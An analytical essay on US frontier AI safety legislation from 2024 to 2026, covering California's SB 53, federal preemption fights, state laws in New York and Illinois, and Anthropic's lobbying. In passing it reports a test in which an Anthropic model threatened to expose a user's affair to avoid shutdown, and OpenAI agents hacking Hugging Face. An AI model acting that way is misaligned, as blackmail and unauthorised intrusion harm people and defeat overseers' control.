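The dates help a little in tracing where the matches came from. Wiener had put the first three into the bill by early July, before most of the bargaining that weakened it. He had Anthropic's public letter from the year before and had just lost a bill to a coalition that strongly opposed prescriptive rules. He could have taken the 15-day figure from the letter, or he could simply have been avoiding unnecessary disputes. The working group had also recommended relying on disclosure, so the third match has at least two possible sources.

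The exclusion of contractors came late, when several companies and trade groups wanted weaker whistleblower rules. Anthropic had asked for it 14 months earlier, but the public record does not show whether it asked again. The exclusion would match Anthropic's letter even if a different company had requested it in 2025. The Senate did not release the records that could settle this.

SB 53 also omits liability for catastrophes, the part of Anthropic's 2024 proposal that would have cost developers most. It lets companies write their own protocols without that deterrent. The law is weaker than the one Anthropic had proposed, even though Anthropic did better in 2025 than in 2024 by the number of matching clauses.

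Amodei says Anthropic wanted a stronger law. In his December 2026 post, as translated by 凤凰网, he wrote that the company had prepared an earlier, stronger draft that became one of the inputs to SB 53. He wrote that Wiener then compromised to win over another large company. Amodei rejects the accusation that Anthropic backed a weakened law by choice, and says the company made clear at the time that SB 53 was only a beginning.

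The endorsement supports the last point because it listed ways to strengthen the law. Mebust's remark about technical assistance also fits the claim that Anthropic contributed to the drafting. But Amodei does not name the other company or describe the stronger draft. Without seeing that draft, people outside the negotiations can't tell whether it included the audits that the legislature later removed or the liability that Anthropic had proposed in 2024. His account is plausible, but it is weak evidence for how much Anthropic changed the bill.

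### The first year

The law took effect in January 2026. The main review so far is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment published that November. *Trust but Verify* calls SB 53 a "critical first step" and says the law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. It describes the law's purpose as producing evidence about AI risks that legislators can use to write better rules later.

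According to the review, California still has to decide how detailed a framework should be, which companies the rules should cover and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. It also says the state needs a stronger system of outside evaluation, better information about serious incidents and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. The first two of these gaps are close to what the legislature cut in 2025, when it removed the audits and narrowed the definition of an incident.

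Scott Singer, the review's lead writer, had also been a lead writer of the working group's report. Cuéllar, who co-wrote the review, had co-led the group and has since moved to Anthropic. They have some reason to favor the approach, so their criticisms are more persuasive than their praise.

Outsiders cannot yet check much for themselves. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until January 2027. The frameworks and model reports are public, but most large developers published something similar before the law required it.

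The law's clearest failure came in the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover the incident and that Wiener called this a mistake. Under the final text, a developer that loses control of a model normally has to report it only if someone is hurt or killed or the harm is catastrophic. The July 2025 version also covered loss of control that damaged property, so it might have applied to the hack. The removal of property damage was one of the less noticed cuts, but in this case it probably mattered more than the fines.

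In August 2026, after the hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The hack, an accident involving OpenAI's own models, prompted the request after a year of Anthropic's public support for the law had not. By December, California lawmakers were considering several bills that would go further, including one by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, whose committee had added the audits in 2025.

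## The attempts to override state AI laws from Washington

In the summer of 2025, while California was still writing SB 53, Congress came close to barring states from enforcing AI laws like it for ten years. Anthropic fought the proposal, so success meant keeping the ban from passing. The ban was more likely to pass than most bills in Congress, few of which become law, because it was part of a budget bill that President Trump badly wanted and the House had already passed.

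### A ban tied to broadband money

The House passed the budget bill, which Trump called the "One Big Beautiful Bill", by a single vote on 22 May 2025. The House text would have stopped states from enforcing any law that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *No state AI law moratorium in One Big Beautiful Bill Act*. Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted at least 200 state laws that the ban would have blocked, on subjects from deepfakes to self-driving cars.

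The ban did not replace the state rules with federal ones. Congress has often overridden state laws, as it did on food labels in 1990, but it normally sets a national rule in their place. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* quotes Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who promoted the ban in the House, as telling a conference that February, "We can't preempt something with nothing."

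Supporters used the budget bill because it needed only a simple majority in the Senate instead of the usual 60 votes. Every provision in such a bill must affect the federal budget enough to satisfy the Senate parliamentarian, the official who interprets the chamber's rules. A ban on state AI laws has no obvious effect on the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz tied it to $500 million of new money for BEAD, a federal programme that extends internet access to poorly served areas. A state that accepted any of the new money would have had to suspend its AI laws or risk losing its share of BEAD's original $42.5 billion as well. The parliamentarian accepted this, which surprised many insiders.

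States could therefore refuse the Senate's offer. The new money averaged $10 million a state, which California could probably have done without. The offer was more tempting to rural states with small budgets. Montana's share of the original BEAD money equalled 22 per cent of its state budget, compared with 0.3 per cent for New York. The measure would have put the most pressure on states that mostly vote Republican, although many conservatives wanted it as protection against California.

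### Who wanted it

An unnamed technology lobbyist told Obsolete that the ban came from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, and that the largest technology companies all wanted it but feared looking greedy. They mostly let trade associations such as the US Chamber of Commerce and INCOMPAS argue for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025). Earlier, when the Trump administration invited ideas for its national AI plan, several companies had asked it to override state laws.

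| | What it told the administration in early 2025 | What it did about the ban |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Replace state laws with a voluntary federal framework | Its chief lobbyist publicly supported preemption |
| Meta | Override state laws that conflict with the administration's agenda | Shared a lobbyist who worked for the ban; had given millions to a group that advertised for it |
| Google | Override state laws and set one national framework for frontier models | Shared the same lobbyist |
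| Amazon | Complained about differing state laws | Shared the same lobbyist |
| Microsoft | Did not mention preemption | Shared the same lobbyist and publicly warned of 50 conflicting approaches |
| Anthropic | Did not mention preemption | Lobbied against the ban |

Anthropic's membership in TechNet complicates its record. TechNet, whose members also included OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon, had asked the administration for a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models until national standards existed. Membership does not show that Anthropic agreed, but a senator who heard from both in June 2025 would have heard different positions.

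### What Anthropic did

Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*, reported on 30 May, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic was lobbying unnamed members of Congress to vote against the ban. White House staff were angry and had come to see Anthropic as an obstacle. Anthropic declined to comment.

Amodei argued against the ban in the New York Times in June. As quoted in The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*, he called it "far too blunt an instrument". He sympathised with the wish to avoid inconsistent state laws, but thought that AI could fundamentally change the world within two years, so it made no sense to freeze policy for ten. To show that the risks were real, he described a test in which one of Anthropic's models threatened to reveal a user's affair to avoid being shut down.

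Amodei proposed a federal transparency standard instead. Developers would have to adopt policies for testing their models, publish those policies along with their plans for reducing risks, and disclose what they had done to make a model safe after testing it. States could meanwhile pass narrow transparency laws, which the national standard could later replace. He was therefore willing to let Congress override state laws if it passed a federal law first. The standard he described in 2025 was modest and would have required roughly what SB 53 did a few months later.

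### Why the Senate voted 99 to 1

With every Democrat against the budget bill, Republican leaders could lose only three of their own senators. At least four had doubts about the ban when Bloomberg Government interviewed them in late June. Marsha Blackburn wanted to protect a Tennessee law that stops people from using AI to imitate musicians without permission. Josh Hawley, who had proposed licensing frontier models in 2023, promised to remove the ban from the bill. Rick Scott wanted states to remain free to experiment, and Ron Johnson thought ten years "might be a little long".

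The ban also had many opponents outside the Senate. The legal blog Inside Privacy lists legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among them. The attorneys general warned that the ban would cancel laws against AI-generated sexual images, deceptive deepfakes and automated phone scams. More than 140 advocacy groups and the campaigning arm of the conservative Heritage Foundation also opposed the ban. Some Republicans also worried about their states' internet grants, according to Axios (2025).

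Cruz nearly rescued the ban by making a deal with Blackburn. They agreed to shorten it to five years and to exempt laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. But these laws were exempt only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, thought the exemptions might not protect the laws Blackburn cared about. She abandoned the deal during the final night of voting and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing an amendment to remove the ban. The amendment passed 99 to 1 early on 1 July.

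The 99 votes to remove the ban exaggerate the opposition to it, and neither Amodei's side nor anyone else won over that many senators. By the time of the vote, four Republicans and the 47 senators on the Democratic side had enough votes to remove the ban, so its supporters gained nothing by voting to keep it. Even Cruz voted to remove the provision, which was his own.

Thom Tillis, a Republican who opposed the wider budget bill, cast the only vote to keep its ban on state AI regulation, according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*.

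The outcome depended on a handful of Republicans, whose stated reasons had little in common with Anthropic's. They talked about musicians, children, deepfakes and states' rights, while Amodei wrote about dangerous models and a national transparency standard. If Blackburn had kept to her deal, a five-year ban might well have passed. It is much harder to identify a vote that Anthropic changed. Albergotti predicted a month beforehand that its lobbying "probably won't make much of a difference", because the ban already faced major obstacles in Congress and the courts.

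Anthropic may still have helped a little. A leading developer's opposition made it harder to present the ban as something the whole industry needed, and private conversations could have mattered without leaving a record. The episode is better evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than of its influence, because the company annoyed the White House by fighting a ban that would have freed it from state rules too.

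The companies that backed the ban may have hurt their own cause. A political consultant to the ban's opponents told Obsolete that the attempt made it harder for national Democrats to speak against state AI bills, as Nancy Pelosi had done with SB 1047.

### The defence bill

Trump and his allies tried again in November 2025, seven weeks after Newsom signed SB 53. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that they were targeting regulation in New York and California. Some of the proposals in circulation would have replaced state rules with a narrow set of federal standards, rather than blocking them without a replacement.

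Meta, OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had argued for a federal standard that would override state laws, according to Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Advocacy groups and California's attorney general wrote to congressional leaders to object. On 2 December Scalise gave up on putting the provision in the defence bill, which he said "wasn't the best place" for it.

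The Republicans and Democrats who led the defence committees had resisted adding the override of state AI laws to their bill, and they had an obvious reason to keep an unrelated dispute out of it. The budget bill's main advantage was that it could pass the Senate with a simple majority, while the defence bill needed 60 votes and therefore some Democratic support.

Amodei wrote in his December 2026 post, as translated by 凤凰网, that several attempts at preemption came up in 2025 and 2026 and that Anthropic put considerable resources into fighting them, mostly in private. Albergotti's reporting on the first attempt makes the private work plausible, but Amodei does not say whom the company persuaded, and the defence committees' resistance is enough to explain the result without Anthropic's lobbying.

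### An executive order instead of a law

Nine days after Scalise gave up, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. A president cannot repeal a state law, but he can direct federal agencies to act against it. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones by 11 March 2026. It also tied broadband money to state AI rules again, as an earlier draft had. Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* describes that draft, which would have withheld leftover BEAD funds, about $21 billion nationwide, from states with too many AI rules.

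On 9 April 2026 xAI sued to block a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems, the only state law the order had singled out. The Justice Department joined the suit later that month, arguing that the law compelled discrimination and so violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on a request to suspend it, according to the law firm Jenner & Block.

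The order thus achieved what two attempts in Congress had not, although only for one company and one law. That law has nothing to do with catastrophic risk, and SB 53 took effect in January as planned. Anthropic could do little to stop an order that needed no votes. Albergotti had suggested in May 2025 that a company's best chance of changing federal policy would be to influence the White House's executive orders, but by then Anthropic had already made enemies there. Amodei says some parts of the government have been hostile to Anthropic partly because it is willing to fight over regulation.

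### Do fifty sets of rules hurt small firms?

*Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), the attorney general's memo creating the Justice Department task force, quotes Trump's argument that 50 different regimes make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". If complying with one state's law cost any company a hypothetical $50,000 a year, complying with 50 such laws would cost $2.5 million. That is a quarter of the revenue of a start-up that takes in $10 million, but only about a hundredth of 1 per cent for a company that takes in $20 billion.

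The argument is fairly strong against laws like Colorado's, which can cover companies that merely use AI, but weak against SB 53, which keeps its heavier duties for large developers. Few start-ups can afford a training run large enough for SB 53 to cover them at all. Complying with 50 state laws also doesn't cost 50 times as much as complying with one if the laws are similar, because a company can write one framework and publish it everywhere.

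Supporters of preemption often say that state laws conflict. When Obsolete's writer asked for two laws with contradictory requirements, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed to 57 different definitions of AI in state legislation. A company can comply with all 57, but it has to pay for legal advice to do so.

Chilson had a better objection to Amodei's article. According to Reason, he said the leading state proposals went well beyond transparency and included audits, liability and even criminal penalties. The choice was therefore between a light federal rule and heavy state ones, not between transparency and nothing. He was right about many of the proposals, though SB 53 lost its audits before it passed. State laws also raise a democratic objection, because if companies follow the strictest state's law everywhere, California's legislature in effect regulates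 people in Texas who cannot vote for it.

Defenders of state laws reply that nobody yet knows which rules work, so it helps if several legislatures try different ones. Weinberg, in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, wants Congress to set a federal floor for risks such as threats to national security and let states go further. Wiener has argued that the companies that tell states to wait for Congress are often the ones that stop Congress from acting. California passed a privacy law in 2018 despite warnings about a patchwork, and six years later the country still had no national privacy law.

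The record since 2023 supports the defenders of state laws, at least on catastrophic risk. Congress has passed no binding safety rules for frontier developers, so overriding state laws would have left almost none in place. A strong federal law would remove much of the case for 50 separate state laws.

### Anthropic's rising price

Attempts to preempt state AI laws resumed in 2026, with more offered in return. The White House published a legislative framework in March, and on 4 June Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call (2026) reported that it would override state laws on AI development for three years. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that it would also give a permanent legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that would write voluntary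 standards. State lawmakers were still alarmed, even though the draft was much narrower than the ten-year ban of 2025, which had also covered the use of AI.

Anthropic told Congress on 10 June not to block state laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). In policy proposals published that month, Amodei and the company defined this as a law at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework, which includes independent evaluation and government power to block dangerous models. Even then, they wanted preemption to be "surgical", so that states would lose authority only over the safety functions that the federal law covered. States could still regulate matters such as child safety and consumer protection.

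A year earlier, a transparency standard would have been enough. By December 2026 Amodei wanted federal rules to serve mainly as a floor, and conceded that the legislative text Anthropic had drafted for Congress that year would have preempted state law too broadly. He attributes the tougher demands partly to a more favourable political climate. Tougher demands also make it easier to oppose any particular bill while supporting federal regulation in principle, which Wiener accuses other companies of doing. Unlike those companies, Anthropic has defended the state laws that would remain in the meantime.

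The Great American AI Act had not become law by December. Stanton (2026) wrote in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation had largely stalled. But Democrats had won both chambers of Congress and would take control in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the differences between state laws to remain after the change in control, though a federal standard is now more likely.

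## State laws after California: New York, Illinois, Massachusetts and others

States kept writing AI laws while Congress argued about overriding them. In his December 2026 post, as translated by 凤凰网, Amodei wrote that the passage of SB 53 had allowed Anthropic to advance stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. He added that the company had also played a key role in passing the country's strongest law, in Illinois. If he is right, people who called SB 53 weak judged it too early, because much of its value lies in what followed.

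A weak law can make a stronger one easier to pass. Legislators in other states can copy its definitions, and companies that have complied with it for a year cannot easily argue that compliance is impossible. Incident reports filed under it may also reveal dangers that call for stricter rules. But opponents of a stricter bill can present the weak law as a reasonable compromise and ask other states to adopt it instead. New York's governor did this within three months of Newsom signing SB 53.

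### The bill New York passed first

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025. Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, both Democrats, sponsored the bill. California's SB 53 still dealt only with whistleblowers and public computing at the time, so it cannot have inspired the New York bill.

The June text of New York's RAISE Act covered any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. According to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*, it also covered any model that a developer had spent at least $5 million training to imitate a frontier model, a technique called knowledge distillation. Developers had to write a safety protocol, publish a redacted copy and show officials the full version on request. The *Guide to the RAISE Act* (2025) puts the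 maximum fine at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

The bill also barred developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm (Willkie Farr & Gallagher, *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements*, 2025). This ban made the bill much closer to SB 1047 than to the version of SB 53 that Newsom later signed.

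Anthropic took no official position, but co-founder Jack Clark criticised the bill on X soon after it passed. He thought its definition of a safety incident was too broad, and that a 72-hour deadline would make companies report trivial events and distract them from real problems. He also worried that multi-million-dollar fines for technical violations could hurt smaller companies. He wrote that any state law should deal narrowly with transparency, and that ideally the country would have a single rule.

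In TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*, Gounardes replied that Clark's criticism "misses the mark" because he had designed the bill not to apply to small companies. He was mostly right, since few small companies spend $100 million training a model, though the $5 million threshold for distilled models could have covered some. Clark's objection to the deadline was consistent with Anthropic's 2024 letter on SB 1047, which asked for 15 days instead of 72 hours. OpenAI, Google and Meta did not answer TechCrunch's request for comment.

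### Hochul's rewrite

A governor of New York can negotiate changes to a bill instead of just signing or vetoing it as it stands. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes how these changes, called chapter amendments, work. The governor agrees on them with the bill's sponsor and the legislature's leaders and signs the original bill, and the legislature amends it in the next session. Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of 2025 to decide on the RAISE Act, and because she could still veto it, the sponsors had to take her requests seriously.

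Hochul proposed replacing the bill's whole text with a nearly word-for-word copy of SB 53, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). The talks at first seemed to have stalled, but she signed the bill on 19 December after the sponsors had won back a few provisions. Companies would have to report a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it had happened, instead of SB 53's 15 days. Safety plans would have to describe in detail how the company would "handle" risks, where Hochul's text had said "approach". A new state office would oversee AI developers.

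The sponsors lost the ban on deploying dangerous models, and the maximum fines fell to a tenth of what the legislature had passed. The law would apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, regardless of how much they spent on training. City & State points out that many AI developers raise huge sums from investors while earning little, and that Chinese companies tend to have lower revenue, so the change could leave serious rivals outside the law.

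An early version of the bill also required independent audits. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, says this requirement met fierce opposition and was not in the text Hochul signed. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes its removal to months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence".

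It is less clear which companies wanted which changes, because the three accounts below do not name the company behind any particular change. Hochul objected in her approval message that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. Gounardes accused technology and venture capital firms of trying to "literally write their own AI safety laws for us".

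OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the law when Hochul signed it, while still calling for federal legislation, according to *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also backed a super PAC that planned to campaign against Bores. The rewrite had addressed most of Clark's complaints. The fines were much smaller, the revenue threshold spared small companies, and the law was mainly about transparency. The 72-hour deadline remained, but Anthropic evidently accepted it. Anthropic may not have asked Hochul for the changes, since copying SB 53 would have produced the same result.

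Bores said the sponsors had "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety". The final law is somewhat stricter than California's but much weaker than the bill New York's legislature had passed, and SB 53 gave Hochul a ready-made text for weakening that bill. Without SB 53, she might have vetoed it, as Newsom had vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 probably made New York more likely to enact some law but less likely to enact a strong one.

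### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois is much better evidence for Amodei's claim. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as modelled in significant part on the laws of California and New York. Like them, it requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, the kind of requirement that both states had dropped.

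The audits start in 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes detailed rules on the auditors' competence, their conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports. However, the auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework, which makes false promises riskier but does little to strengthen weak ones. For example, the auditor should notice if a company promises to test every model for help with biological weapons and then skips the test, but a company that never promised such a test can still pass.

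| | California's SB 53 | New York, as passed in June 2025 | New York, as agreed in December 2025 | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of the main duties | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, or distilled for at least $5 million | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Outside audits | None | In an early version | None | Yearly from 2028 |
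| Maximum fine | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Blocking power | None | None, but developers could not deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk | None | None |
| Developers' positions | Anthropic in favour | Anthropic undecided, with criticism from Clark | Anthropic and OpenAI in favour | Anthropic and OpenAI in favour |

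The House passed the bill unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it, according to the Daily Herald. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it before it passed. TechNet, a trade group that both companies belonged to in 2025, objected to the audits. Its representative told a committee on 20 May that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or clear guidance, the Springfield Business Journal reported. This objection resembles Anthropic's 2024 argument that nobody yet knew what a good safety protocol contained, but it is weaker against an audit that only checks whether a company did what it promised.

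It is unclear whether Anthropic's role was as important as Amodei says. In June he had written more modestly that the company was "helping to pass" the law. Anthropic did support the bill, and its support probably helped the audits survive. California and New York had both removed audits from their bills when the industry was largely against them. In Illinois, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, legislators faced a "fierce tech lobby" that did not include Anthropic or OpenAI. Trade associations cannot easily call an audit unworkable when two of the leading developers they represent say they can accept one.

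But the same evidence supports giving OpenAI about as much credit. Amodei's theory is that a bill needs at least one large company besides Anthropic to stop opposing it, and in Illinois that company was OpenAI. The votes were so lopsided that the bill might have passed without either company's support, perhaps with weaker audits. Amodei does not say what Anthropic did, for example whether it drafted the audit clause or persuaded a reluctant legislator. His claim is plausible if it means that Anthropic was one of several important supporters, but no public evidence shows that the law depended on Anthropic.

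WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* reports that AI safety experts said the law would be the country's leading check on the major AI companies.

### The liability bill

That spring, OpenAI had also backed a very different Illinois bill, SB 3444, under which a frontier developer would not be liable if its model killed or seriously injured 100 or more people or did more than $1 billion of property damage. Fortune (2026) reported that the protection covered cases where AI caused or materially enabled the use of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The state safety laws are meant to prevent much the same catastrophes.

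Anthropic opposed SB 3444. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, called the bill "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". The company's opposition was consistent with the liability it had proposed for SB 1047 in 2024.

OpenAI can support both bills without contradiction, because a company may accept predictable duties before an accident in return for protection from ruinous lawsuits afterwards. This exchange can be reasonable if the duties are strict enough to prevent most accidents, but a yearly check on whether a company keeps its own promises would be very little to require in return for immunity.

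### Massachusetts and the next ceiling

In September 2026, the two companies disagreed again, this time over a Massachusetts Senate proposal that would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess their models' catastrophic risks. Anthropic and AI safety groups supported the proposal, while OpenAI and Google opposed it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, which draws on The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

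The proposal is considerably stricter than the Illinois law. Three times a year, evaluators would examine the models themselves, so a company could no longer satisfy them just by following a weak framework. The fixed interval is a bit crude, because a developer might have to retest an unchanged model but could release a new one the day after an evaluation. Tying evaluations to major changes in a model would fix this.

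Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI instead wrote to the legislators on 18 and 19 August that Massachusetts should copy Illinois. OpenAI used the Illinois law much as Hochul had used SB 53, as a reason for the next state to go no further, although uniform rules do save companies money and OpenAI had already accepted the Illinois audits. A company can truthfully say that it favours regulation while supporting each moderate law and opposing the stricter one that follows.

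This is one of the clearer cases of Anthropic asking for a rule that its main competitors did not want and that would cost it money too. Its support has not yet produced a law. The language is part of a larger economic development bill, and in September a conference committee, which reconciles the two chambers' versions, still had to decide whether to keep it. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published in late October by AEI, a conservative think tank, covers frontier AI laws only in California, New York and Illinois. In December Amodei still spoke of advancing a bill in Massachusetts and did not say that it had passed.

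### Florida, Tennessee, Utah and Louisiana

Amodei also says that Anthropic advanced bills stronger than SB 53 in the other four states, but he does not name the bills, describe their requirements or say that any became law. They had probably not passed by late October, since AEI's comparison includes none of these states. CSIS's comparison, which runs to June 2026, does not include them among its six notable state bills either.

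Stricter bills in other states are weak evidence that SB 53 opened the way for stronger rules, because a legislator can introduce a strict bill in any state at any time, and most bills fail. Some stricter bills also came before SB 53 became law. In July 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared SB 53 with the RAISE Act and a Michigan bill. CSIS says the Michigan bill would require outside audits but is not close to passing. The Carnegie Endowment attributed the general turn towards transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047. By that account, SB 53 was one result of a trend that the defeat of SB 1047, a stronger bill, had helped to start.

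Anthropic made some progress by finding legislators willing to consider such bills in four states with Republican governors, after a Republican president had told states to stop regulating AI. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly ignoring the warning. SB 53 may have helped by showing that a state could pass such a law without driving its AI companies away. But dangerous new models and worried voters could have had the same effect, and Amodei offers no way to separate their influence from the law's.

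CSIS compared several bills and found that the strictest had failed to gain support, and that the ones that passed mostly wrote the industry's existing practices into law. It published the comparison before hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026.

### California's second round

On 7 December 2026, the first day of the new session, California legislators introduced more than a dozen bills on AI. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would amend SB 53. The main changes appear in her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) and blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's detailed reading of the text, *RTFB* (2026).

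| | SB 53 | AB 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers spending over $100 million a year on frontier research and development |
| Outside checks | None required | Evaluators whom the state assigns to work inside the company |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger | 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk |
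| Blocking power | None | Emergency orders to suspend a model's training, use or release |

The new threshold is the same as the EU's. Measuring a company's spending instead of its revenue would also cover well-funded developers that New York's law leaves out because they have little revenue. Developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risks both before using it internally and before releasing it. These risks would include recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. The state would assign the evaluators, so a company could not choose a lenient one.

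Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, goes further. Developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between research, serving customers and reducing risks, and outsiders would verify the figures. The state's Office of Emergency Services could then limit the share that goes to frontier research and set a minimum for reducing risks. For example, it might order a hypothetical developer that uses 60 per cent of its computing power for research and 5 per cent for safety to change those shares to 50 and 10 per cent. Under a percentage limit, a company that doubles its computing power could still do far more research than before. But the office could also delay the internal use of models that automate AI research, which would slow such a company more directly.

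These bills show how a weak law can help legislators write a stronger one. AB 1's drafters could build on SB 53 by lowering its thresholds, shortening its deadlines and adding powers. But SB 53 supplied little of the evidence that was supposed to justify stricter rules. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says it is unclear whether any incident of the past year met the law's reporting threshold, and that much of what the public knows about the recent accidents came from companies' voluntary reports. The accidents created the demand for a stronger law, and SB 53's failure to cover them gave legislators a specific gap to fix.

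The politics have also changed. Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, both support new rules, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). State Attorney General Rob Bonta is sponsoring AB 1 and SB 27. Mowshowitz, who endorses both bills, writes that SB 27 would have been well outside the range of acceptable opinion a year earlier.

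The first support from inside the AI companies came from individual employees. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI backed both bills, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called them urgent and hoped that Google would support them. Microsoft published a white paper calling for legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities and for government evaluation of advanced models. Supporting such rules in general commits a company to much less than endorsing a bill with specific numbers.

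Amodei's post appeared at almost the same time. He promised that Anthropic would support internal risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, employee-like access for evaluators, a waiting period to slow recursive self-improvement, and rules that delay or block dangerous releases. AB 1 and SB 27 together include versions of nearly all of these, but he did not mention either bill. He wrote that Anthropic would support bills or propose amendments depending on how well the bills matched its ideas.

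Amodei also hinted at what it might want to amend. He argued that an agency with unlimited power to block models may become lax because nobody forces it to follow a careful procedure, and that an agency that has to justify its decisions, for instance to a court, tends to be stricter. He acknowledged that this can look like a company protecting its own interests, and he gave no examples of such agencies. His argument is more convincing for ordinary releases, when a few weeks in court may do no harm, than for the emergencies AB 1 is meant for. If a model is already breaking into other companies' computers, a state that has to win a court case first may act too late.

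## Anthropic's federal proposal and the leaked draft bill of 2026

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI law that Anthropic was showing to congressional offices. Under the draft, the government could block a dangerous model only by persuading a judge, which gave Amodei a particular reason to defend courts that December. Safety advocates who had expected more from Anthropic were furious. Because Anthropic had published a proposal in June, the draft offers a rare chance to compare what the company asks for in private with what it asks for in public.

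### The Advanced AI Framework

Anthropic (2026) released its Advanced AI Framework on 10 June, alongside the essay in which Amodei called for a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration. The rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53, and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would cover well-funded companies with little revenue, which are exempt from SB 53's heavier duties.

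These developers would have to test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up or worsen the other three. They would publish a safety framework, a report on each significantly more capable model, and an assessment of their overall risk at least every six months. They would also have to protect their model weights against outsiders and disloyal employees, and regularly try to break into their own systems.

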